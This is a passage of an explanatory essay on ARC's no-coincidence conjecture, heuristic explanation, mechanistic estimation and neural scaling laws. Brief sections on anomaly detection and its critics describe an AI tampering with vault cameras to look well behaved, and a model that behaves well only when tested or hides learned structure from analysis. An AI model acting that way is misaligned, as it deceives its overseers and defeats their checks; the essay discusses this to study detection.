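The small XOR networks each had thousands of explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries about the opposite case, in which a computation has a striking property but no explanation of manageable length. ARC's conjecture about random circuits is the closest AI research has come to a formal principle of sufficient reason. It concerns only facts that would be an outrageous coincidence if there were no reason for them, which are not the same as unlikely facts.

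### Surprising facts and unlikely ones

The chance that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance of the sequence HTTHTHHHTTHTHTTTHHTH is exactly the same, but nobody would find it surprising. The philosopher Paul Horwich explained the difference by what each outcome does to our prior assumptions. Suppose we had given odds of one in 10,000 that the coin has two heads. After twenty heads, the odds that it has two heads rather than being fair are

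(1/10,000 × 1) : (9,999/10,000 × 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 105 : 1.

The irregular sequence has no such effect, because we had no halfway plausible hypothesis that would have made it likely. On this view, an unlikely fact is surprising if an alternative that isn't too far-fetched would have made it much more likely.

Mathematical facts are necessarily true, but people still judge some of them to be too much of a coincidence. Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates this with the digits of π. Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion in the long run, though nobody has proved it. In the first million decimal places, 3 occurs 100,229 times, well within the usual range for random digits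 (100,000, give or take about 300). If 3's long-run share were 11%, there would have to be a reason for it that had no effect on the first million digits, and nobody can see any sign of one.

Chebyshev's bias looks like a coincidence but turned out to be a real pattern. Odd primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below 100, 13 of them leave 3 and only 11 leave 1, though one might expect a tie, and the primes that leave 1 don't take the lead until 26,861. The informal reason is that the two classes balance in a count that also includes the squares of primes, at half weight. Odd squares always leave 1, so there are slightly fewer primes in that class. As of 2025, mathematicians could prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the hypothesis and its generalised form in November 2026, long after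 people had understood the reason for the bias, though the standard argument also needs a further assumption about the zeros involved.

Gowers's principle is much weaker than the PSR. It doesn't require the millionth digit of π to have any explanation beyond the calculation that produces it.

### The conjecture

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false, and chose to state it for logic circuits. A circuit is reversible if none of its gates loses information, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

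ARC conjectures that there is a checking algorithm V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π as input and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.

- For every circuit C that has property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of that π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

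The advice plays the part of the reason. Without the second condition, V could accept everything, and without the first it could reject everything.

To see why P would be a coincidence, treat the circuit as a random shuffle of all the strings. An input that ends in n zeros still has 2n free bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

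(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 3, the circuit handles 9 bits and has 64 inputs to consider, each with a one-in-eight chance. The left-hand formula gives (7/8)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.00019, or about one in 5,000. The right-hand formula gives e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000, which is close enough for this purpose. For n = 10, the chance is below one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

Some circuits nevertheless have P. The simplest one flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. Noticing this structure makes it obvious why P holds. ARC conjectures, roughly, that every circuit with P has some structure that a short string can describe.

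The advice doesn't have to prove that P holds. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Then only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits will have P by luck, and V must accept them. The advice can only point out that they leave the first n bits alone, so V will also accept the circuits of this kind that lack P. A reason in this sense only has to show that an apparently outrageous coincidence is an ordinary one, which is less than Leibniz wanted from a sufficient reason.

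ARC arrived at this odd-looking property after simpler ones failed. It first tried the property of outputting 1 on every input. But many kinds of random circuit give the same output on almost every input, so that property isn't surprising, and V could simply have tried a few random inputs without needing any advice. This shortcut doesn't work for property P, because in a typical random circuit with n = 100, someone would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs before finding one that violates P.

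### The link to NP = coNP

The 99% separates the conjecture from a major open question in computer science, whether NP and coNP are the same. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Whether a formula can be made true is in NP, because values that make it true are such a proof. Whether a formula can never be made true is in coNP, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every formula that can't be made true. Most researchers expect that none exists, which would mean that NP and coNP differ.

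Deciding whether a circuit has P is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is false on every input. Given any formula F on n bits, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit flips every bit of z if F(x) is false and changes nothing otherwise. If z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros exactly when F(x) is true. So the circuit has P if and only if no x makes F true.

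If V could never accept a circuit without P, the advice would amount to a short proof of P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC instead allows V to wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, as well as rare circuits built to cause such errors. This makes the conjecture much weaker, so it may be true even if NP and coNP differ. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't settle it, because nobody could prove that no circuit has P by luck.

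### From circuits to networks

ARC studies circuits to help understand trained networks. GPT-4 predicts text far better than a network with random weights, and the chance of randomly drawing weights that perform this well is negligible. ARC infers by the same reasoning that GPT-4's weights have some structure that explains the low error.

In one way the inference is unnecessary, since we already know that the error is low because training reduced it. The no-coincidence principle adds a version of the component claim. It implies that the finished network contains the structure, and that one could point it out to an algorithm that knows only the weights. ARC says that if the conjecture turned out to be false for an interesting reason, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

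The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect the explanations to be simple or intelligible. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate, for instance, how often the network will do something catastrophic. ARC gives up on human understanding because it doesn't think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

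Random circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a closer test bed. The estimate for circuits relies on a random circuit giving unrelated outputs for different inputs, so they worked out when networks with random weights do the same. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the non-linear step σ averages to zero over normally distributed inputs to σ.

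ReLU fails this test. Its average is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so all inputs push the next layer partly in the same direction. Two inputs whose activations are uncorrelated at one layer have a correlation of 1/π ≈ 0.32 at the next, then 0.49, then 0.60, and in a deep enough network the correlation gets close to 1. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU removes the effect, and the S-shaped function tanh does not have it.

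Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property that is supposed to be rare is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As stated, this property is too common. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an all-negative output, so about 37% of random networks should have the property. V can't accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would make the property rare. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

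### Explanations without proof

ARC's candidate language for the advice string is what it calls heuristic explanation. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) contrasts it with the compact proofs used on small transformers, which must allow for the worst case wherever errors can't be shown to cancel. A heuristic explanation instead rests on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. The main form of this assumption, which ARC calls the presumption of independence, is that two quantities are treated as unrelated until there is a reason not to.

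In the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) with random inputs, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming the brackets are independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the whole circuit. But both brackets use x₂, and accounting for this corrects the estimate to 1/8.

Number theorists have long argued in this way about twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. A number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If the chances for N and N + 2 were independent, there should be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But they aren't quite independent, because if N is odd then so is N + 2, and divisibility by 3, 5 and every other prime has similar effects. Correcting for these effects multiplies the estimate by 1.32, to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169. This argument explains why mathematicians expect there to be infinitely many twin primes, though it doesn't prove it.

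Such explanations can be revised, as the first estimate for twin primes was. Interpretability researchers already rely on them. When researchers studying InceptionV1 explained a late curve detector by its connection to an earlier one, they assumed that no other neuron cancels the signal, and nobody objected. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. Its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did, because it approximated the error terms rather than bounding them. However, the estimates come with no guarantee.

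A rule is needed for comparing explanations of this kind, since anyone can make a fact unsurprising by adding enough assumptions. ARC proposes to count surprise in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

The first term counts everything in the explanation that just happens to be so. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose two halves feed into one final gate. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

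| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Fact, given explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR, which is true ¾ of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns show that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so the circuit computes "X or not X", which is always true. In the third row, noticing the NOT gates hardly helps until one also notices the other gates, so a search that accepted only large improvements might stop at 107 bits.

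This puts an explanation and the behaviour it covers in the same units, so one can check the simplicity claim directly. It also means that a list of a network's memorised answers is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. For the network trained on random labels, no other explanation would have a lower total for almost any set of labels.

### One regularity, two reasons

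Even if we know that a regularity has a reason, its instances may not all have the same one. Fermat's test for prime numbers is an example. A number n passes if aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n for every a below n that shares no factor with n.

Every prime p passes. Multiplying the numbers 1, 2, …, p − 1 by a and taking remainders only reorders them. (For p = 5 and a = 2, they become 2, 4, 1, 3.) So the product of the list has the same remainder before and after, even though the multiplication introduced a factor of aᵖ⁻¹. That factor must therefore leave a remainder of 1.

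The number 561 also passes, but it is 3 × 11 × 17. Since 3, 11 and 17 are prime, a², a¹⁰ and a¹⁶ leave a remainder of 1 on division by 3, 11 and 17 respectively. 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, so a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by all three primes, and hence by 561. From 2 to 1,000, the only numbers that pass the test are the 168 primes and 561. Someone who tested them without knowing any theory would have taken 561 for a prime.

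ARC hopes to use this kind of difference to catch AI systems that look well behaved for the wrong reason, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. In its standard illustration, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and cameras show the diamond in place. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there, but one day they might show it because the AI has tampered with them. An explanation of why the picture normally looks right should fail in that case, just as the argument about reordering fails for 561. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

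### Matching random samples

Since 2025, ARC has spent most of its effort on a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is that an algorithm that works from the structure can always estimate the average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation.

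In ARC's full statement, the network M has weights θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a random x. An estimator G reads the weights, the context and an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. It gets as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network would take, up to a constant factor, and its error must satisfy

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where E is an average, Var is the variance, and the right-hand side is the typical squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. The context is there to prevent cheating. If there were only one number to estimate, π could simply contain it. With a fresh random context each time, π has to describe something more general about the network.

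G must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, G may never assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Say a circuit has 20 input bits, and a rough look at its structure suggests an average output of 0. G then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but G may count only the hundred cases it has examined, so its estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. Even if the circuit always outputs 1, G needs an explanation of why before it can give 1 as its estimate. Sampling can show that there is a reason for a pattern without indicating what the reason is. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, is accompanied by the suggestion that the principle might serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability; such a definition would make no reference to people.

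It isn't obvious that such a restricted method can match sampling. ARC considers a circuit on 100 bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation suggests 50%. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. One possibility is that some gates share inputs, as in the example with x₂, and π can include this information. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations happen to give 1. Then π should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G should check the 1,024 cases. ARC calls the leftover 1% "unexplainable randomness". The gates determine all 1,024 outputs, so the 1% isn't a brute fact, but no explanation of it is shorter than going through every case. So even ARC's principle allows regularities that have no simple explanation, as long as they are small enough to check directly.

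### An estimator for untrained networks

In May 2026, ARC showed that the principle can work for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with n neurons per layer and normally distributed inputs. They aimed to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

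The first layer shows how this is possible. Each neuron there multiplies its inputs by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then adds the results. The total is normally distributed with standard deviation s = √(w₁² + w₂² + …). After ReLU, its average is exactly s/√(2π). With two inputs and weights 0.6 and 0.8, s = 1 and the average is 0.399. Estimating the average from 10,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

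Deeper layers are harder because the activations are no longer normally distributed or independent. The algorithm therefore summarises their distribution at each layer using cumulants, which include the averages, the covariances between pairs of neurons, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants in a simple way, and the algorithm approximates the effect of ReLU. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of roughly 1/nᴷ, so raising K improves accuracy.

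For a squared error of order ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and the best version of the algorithm takes n/ε², which is faster by a factor of the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, for error targets that are small enough, and for polynomials in place of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU, four hidden layers and a width of 256, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. (That counts arithmetic operations. On a clock it was often slower than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code.)

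The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. It was around a thousandfold for two hidden layers and between tenfold and a hundredfold for four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4, though the theory implies that it would again do better in a wider network. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, then invited outsiders to beat the algorithm on networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, and promised at least $100,000 in prizes over the later rounds.

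The method could matter for safety when estimating the probability of rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs will usually miss an event with a probability of one in 500,000. With about the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of that size with a relative error below 30%. They also point out that ordinary training has the same limitation as sampling, because the network doesn't learn to avoid a disastrous output that never occurs during training.

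*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes methods that roughly match sampling on several other random problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula. The methods still lag behind sampling on one of these problems, the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. ARC went on to conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with N samples, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. Under the conjecture, some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true in several cases, including random formulas, but false in general.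 An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The result does not refute the original principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling.

### What happens when a network learns

All of these estimators depend on the weights being random. In an untrained network the low-order cumulants matter most, so it is safe to drop the rest. Training can make a particular high-order combination of neurons decisive, and the algorithm would then drop it. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates get worse as the weights become less random.

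ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, and the missing inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes them. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution. The description of that distribution would be the explanation, and the existing methods can handle the remaining noise. Nobody has yet done this for an interesting case.

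David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone will. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended his critical posts to readers who want to understand the objections. Matolcsi finds even the mathematical principle dubious. One of his examples is the Hadamard conjecture that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. If each pair of rows agreed in half of their places only by independent chance, large grids of this kind would almost never exist. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect them to exist for every multiple of four, yet ARC's researchers could find no simple reason why. ARC is thus more or less committed to saying that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

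He worries more about facts that a model picks up from its data. A full explanation of why GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" would involve an election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the network. An explanation of the network would therefore take the pairing as given. But if an explanation may take learned patterns as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, and that pattern could conceal deception. There is also an opposite danger. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and a search for the best explanation of its knowledge could use up all its resources rediscovering gravity.

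ARC's general answer is that an explanation need only go as deep as the model does. Training already decides, in effect, which facts to store and which to derive, and a search that runs alongside training could copy those decisions. Matolcsi replies that training makes these decisions to predict accurately, which gives no assurance that the search would devote effort to understanding deception. ARC's June 2026 overview gives a different answer for facts about the world. How often people ask a chatbot for help with homework can only be measured, and sampling is a safe way to do it because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone. The weights might have been, so they need stricter treatment. This distinction is sensible, but training copies facts about the world into the weights, so it also has to be drawn within the network.

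A different kind of problem comes from indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The two programs might behave identically for different reasons, and after scrambling, nobody could tell from the code which reason applied. ARC accepts that if someone obfuscated a network's weights in this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

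This doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exists. For a scrambled circuit, the advice could be the original circuit, an explanation of it, and the scrambler's random choices. V could then repeat the scrambling and check that it produces the scrambled circuit. This advice is short and easy to check, but no one could find it from the scrambled circuit alone. The same was true of the random labels generated from a starting number.

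ARC's plan is to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights, before anything can hide it. If explanations are no harder to find than models, as Christiano conjectured, this would roughly double the computation needed for training. The plan wouldn't work for a network whose training nobody recorded, such as an older model that a company keeps building on. Relying on it also means giving up part of the component claim, because the reason would still lie in the network's parts but people would need the network's history to find it. Ordinary training has no evident tendency to hide structure, and researchers found the curve detectors and the rotation method in finished weights. The worry is about the worst case, which might include a capable model that has learned to hide something.

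The plan has no worked example, so it is unknown how well it would work. ARC's Michael Winer writes in the overview that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which it has to identify learned structure and pass it on to an estimator. He says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

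## Scaling laws and sudden abilities

Some regularities appear only across a series of networks, so nobody could find them by taking one network apart. When a laboratory trains a series of language models, each larger than the last, their loss falls along a curve smooth enough that researchers can estimate the next model's loss before training it. (The loss is again the average of −ln(p), where p is now the model's probability for the token that actually comes next.) If the reason for the curve lies in the networks' parts, it must be something that all the models in the series share, but it may instead lie in the text they learn from.

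### The curve

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of a language model with N parameters follows a power law,

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant, as long as the model has enough data and training time. They found similar laws for the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the amount of computation. The returns are small but steady. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5% whatever the starting size, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

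Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put size and data (D) into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained on less text.

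The exponent for size rose from 0.076 to 0.34 largely because the second formula puts the irreducible loss in a separate term, E. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and 1.7 of that is irreducible. Halving the remaining 0.3 lowers the total by only 7.5%, so fitting the same models without E gives a much smaller exponent. This matters because each proposed explanation of the law predicts an exponent.

### Skills that are needed less and less often

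Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain the law by supposing that predicting text draws on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first. The k-th most frequently used quantum is needed with a frequency p_k proportional to k^−(α+1).

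Now suppose that lacking a skill adds a fixed amount Δ to the loss whenever the text calls for that skill. A model with the first n skills then has an excess loss of

L_n − L_∞ = Δ Σ p_k, summed over all k > n.

For large n the sum is close to an integral:

∫ k^−(α+1) dk from n to ∞ = n^−α / α.

So the excess loss is proportional to n^−α. With α = 1, for example, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first skill is needed in 61% of cases. A model with 10 skills lacks the one it needs in 5.8% of cases, a model with 20 in 3.0%, and a model with 100 in 0.6%. Doubling the number of skills roughly halves the excess loss.

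If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. Learning rare skills then requires a lot of text, and the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the size exponent α. Hoffmann's results fit this fairly well, since a size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the measured value was 0.28. Kaplan's results don't fit, because his data exponent is larger than his size exponent. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the reasoning to models that read the same text several times. Repetition supplies no new rare skills, so a larger model should help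 less when fresh text is scarce.

The theory works well on a task designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. Some puzzles were much more common than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks or the training data grew, while individual puzzles went abruptly from unsolved to solved, roughly in order of frequency. The loss fell faster during training than the theory predicts, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates this exponent but accurately predicts the one for model size.

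Testing the theory on language models is harder because nobody has a list of their skills. Michaud and colleagues used the six smallest models in the Pythia family, leaving out the seventh because it did not fit the curve. The loss of these six fell with an exponent of 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall off with a slope of −1.083. To find the skills, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They computed how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on each token, then grouped tokens with similar results, assuming that the model handles these in the same way. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24.

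Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and describe the match as very rough. On the puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. Subtracting the irreducible loss, as Hoffmann did, would also change the exponent to about 0.35 and the predicted slope to −1.35, which fits the measured −1.24 no worse than −1.083 does. The test is therefore too imprecise to give the theory much support.

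Michaud and colleagues say that if the theory is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta. That would support the component claim, but the list would be enormous. With an exponent of 0.083, a model needs about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss. The scaling law can be short only because it depends on how often the skills are needed, not on what they do.

### Explanations from geometry

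Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the same kind of law without mentioning skills or any other parts. They treat the data as points on a surface of d dimensions, where d is much smaller than the number of values needed to write down one input. A network with N parameters can, in effect, divide the surface into about N patches and fit a simple function to each. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). A straight-line fit to a smooth curve is off by about the square of the patch's width, and the loss grows with the square of that error, which gives

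L ∝ N^(−4/d).

If d = 4, a network with 16 times as many parameters has patches half as wide, errors a quarter as large and a sixteenth of the loss. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula by training networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks, which let them vary d and measure it separately from the exponent. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. For language, the estimate of d depends on which exponent one uses, because 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions and 0.34 implies about 12.

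*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from how networks store features. A model whose activations are lists of m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it has to represent far more features than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also slightly activates the others. Among any 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair has a squared overlap of 0.00098 or more, which is very close to 1/m. If interference causes most of the excess loss, doubling the model's width, m, should halve that loss.

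Liu and colleagues checked this in a toy network that compresses a list of features and then tries to recover it. They adjusted weight decay to control how much superposition the network used. With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. As in the quanta result, this gives a power law only if the feature frequencies follow one. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

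They then examined four families of open language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models' token directions overlapped by about the expected amount, and the excess loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla. Both figures are slightly below the predicted 1. Of the three theories, this one has the most direct support from language models, because its prediction comes from geometry rather than from a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the frequency of skills. But Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy model mathematically, and they studied only the loss from storing features, not the loss from what the layers compute with them.

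| Explanation | Source of the power law | Predicted exponent | What should change the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Rare skills that the model has not learned | α for size, α/(α+1) for data | Training text that calls on skills in different proportions |
| Data dimension | Patches of the data surface that are too coarse | 4/d for size | Data with more or fewer dimensions |
| Superposition | Interference between features | about 1 for width | Growth in depth instead of width |

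All of the explanations imply a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but the last column shows how much they differ in practice. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives the same kind of line without assuming any power laws in the data, from barriers of varying height that a network has to cross during training. A straight line is therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms, just as passing a test was weak evidence for any one of the XOR circuits. More than one of the theories could also be right. One might apply to narrow models and another to wide ones, or the loss might have several sources that shrink together.

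Each of these accounts gives a short, intelligible explanation of the law, but they offer less support for the component claim. Quanta are parts, but the exponent comes from how often they are needed to predict the text. The superposition account concerns features in general and doesn't depend on any particular one. Sharma and Kaplan's argument would apply to any flexible method of fitting curves, not just neural networks.

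### Abilities that seem to appear at once

The smooth fall in loss can accompany abrupt changes in what models can do. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 with a few billion parameters, for example, almost never got three-digit sums right, while the full version usually did. (This is not weak emergence in Bedau's sense.)

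Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is then p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
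| 95% | 60% |

When a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, steady improvement on single tokens looks like no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, and the jump largely disappeared. They also found that most of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

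This explains the shape of the score but not why p increases. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Still, the reply weakens the claim that such abilities are unpredictable, because someone who had tracked p in the smaller models could have predicted the rise in the score.

Michaud and colleagues propose almost the opposite, that a smooth average is made up of many small jumps. Across the Pythia models, the loss on a few individual tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it fell gradually. They suggest that predicting tokens that improve gradually takes many skills, which models acquire at different sizes. The hypothesis is hard to refute with such curves, because it can explain a sudden drop as one skill and a gradual decline as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some sudden drops could be noise, because they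 had only one training run for each size, and that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth at every level.

Looking inside a model can settle questions that cannot be settled from the curves alone. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text, form within a short period early in training. The loss curve has a visible bump during this period, and models abruptly become better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this improvement by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The difference is continuous, so an all-or-nothing score cannot have produced the jump.

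An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models shouldn't be able to form induction heads or show the jump. Olsson and colleagues saw no jump in such models, but it appeared when they altered the architecture so that a single layer was enough. The mechanism may also explain why the jump is sudden. Neither head helps much with repeated text until the other is partly in place, and from then on, any improvement in one makes the other more useful. The evidence is weaker for larger models, where it is mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as the jump.

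A sudden gain in performance can also follow slow changes inside a network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built internal features while still performing poorly, then mastered the whole task. Unlike networks that grok, they had not memorised the training examples first.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that emergence, as complexity scientists use the word, requires that a description with a few effective variables can replace one with very many. By that standard, a sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient. Induction heads have a good claim to count as emergent, because the rule "find the last occurrence and copy what came next" replaces a long calculation over many activations. The ability to add three-digit numbers would count only if someone had a similarly compact account of how the model does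 it. The helix is a candidate, but the thousands of separate formulas needed for GPT-J's neurons make it doubtful that the helix is enough.

### Whether deep learning's success is a brute fact

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have argued that the predictive success of deep networks is a brute, contingent fact that nobody understands theoretically. They contrast a network that reads handwritten digits with a program that computes factorials. People can state the factorial function in one line, so it doesn't matter how a correct program computes it, but nobody can state the function that classifies every image of a digit correctly. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard collection has 70,000 labelled images. People can observe that a trained network succeeds on new images, but they cannot derive its success from what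 they know about the task.

In this argument, "brute" means that no theory has explained the fact so far. The comparison with factorials does not show that the fact has no explanation. The later quanta and superposition theories explain why larger networks do better, given certain facts about the data and about how networks store features. They are also consistent with the failures. Random labels require a separate piece of knowledge for every photograph, and none of it helps with other photographs, so the quanta theory implies no improvement on new photographs, and none occurs.

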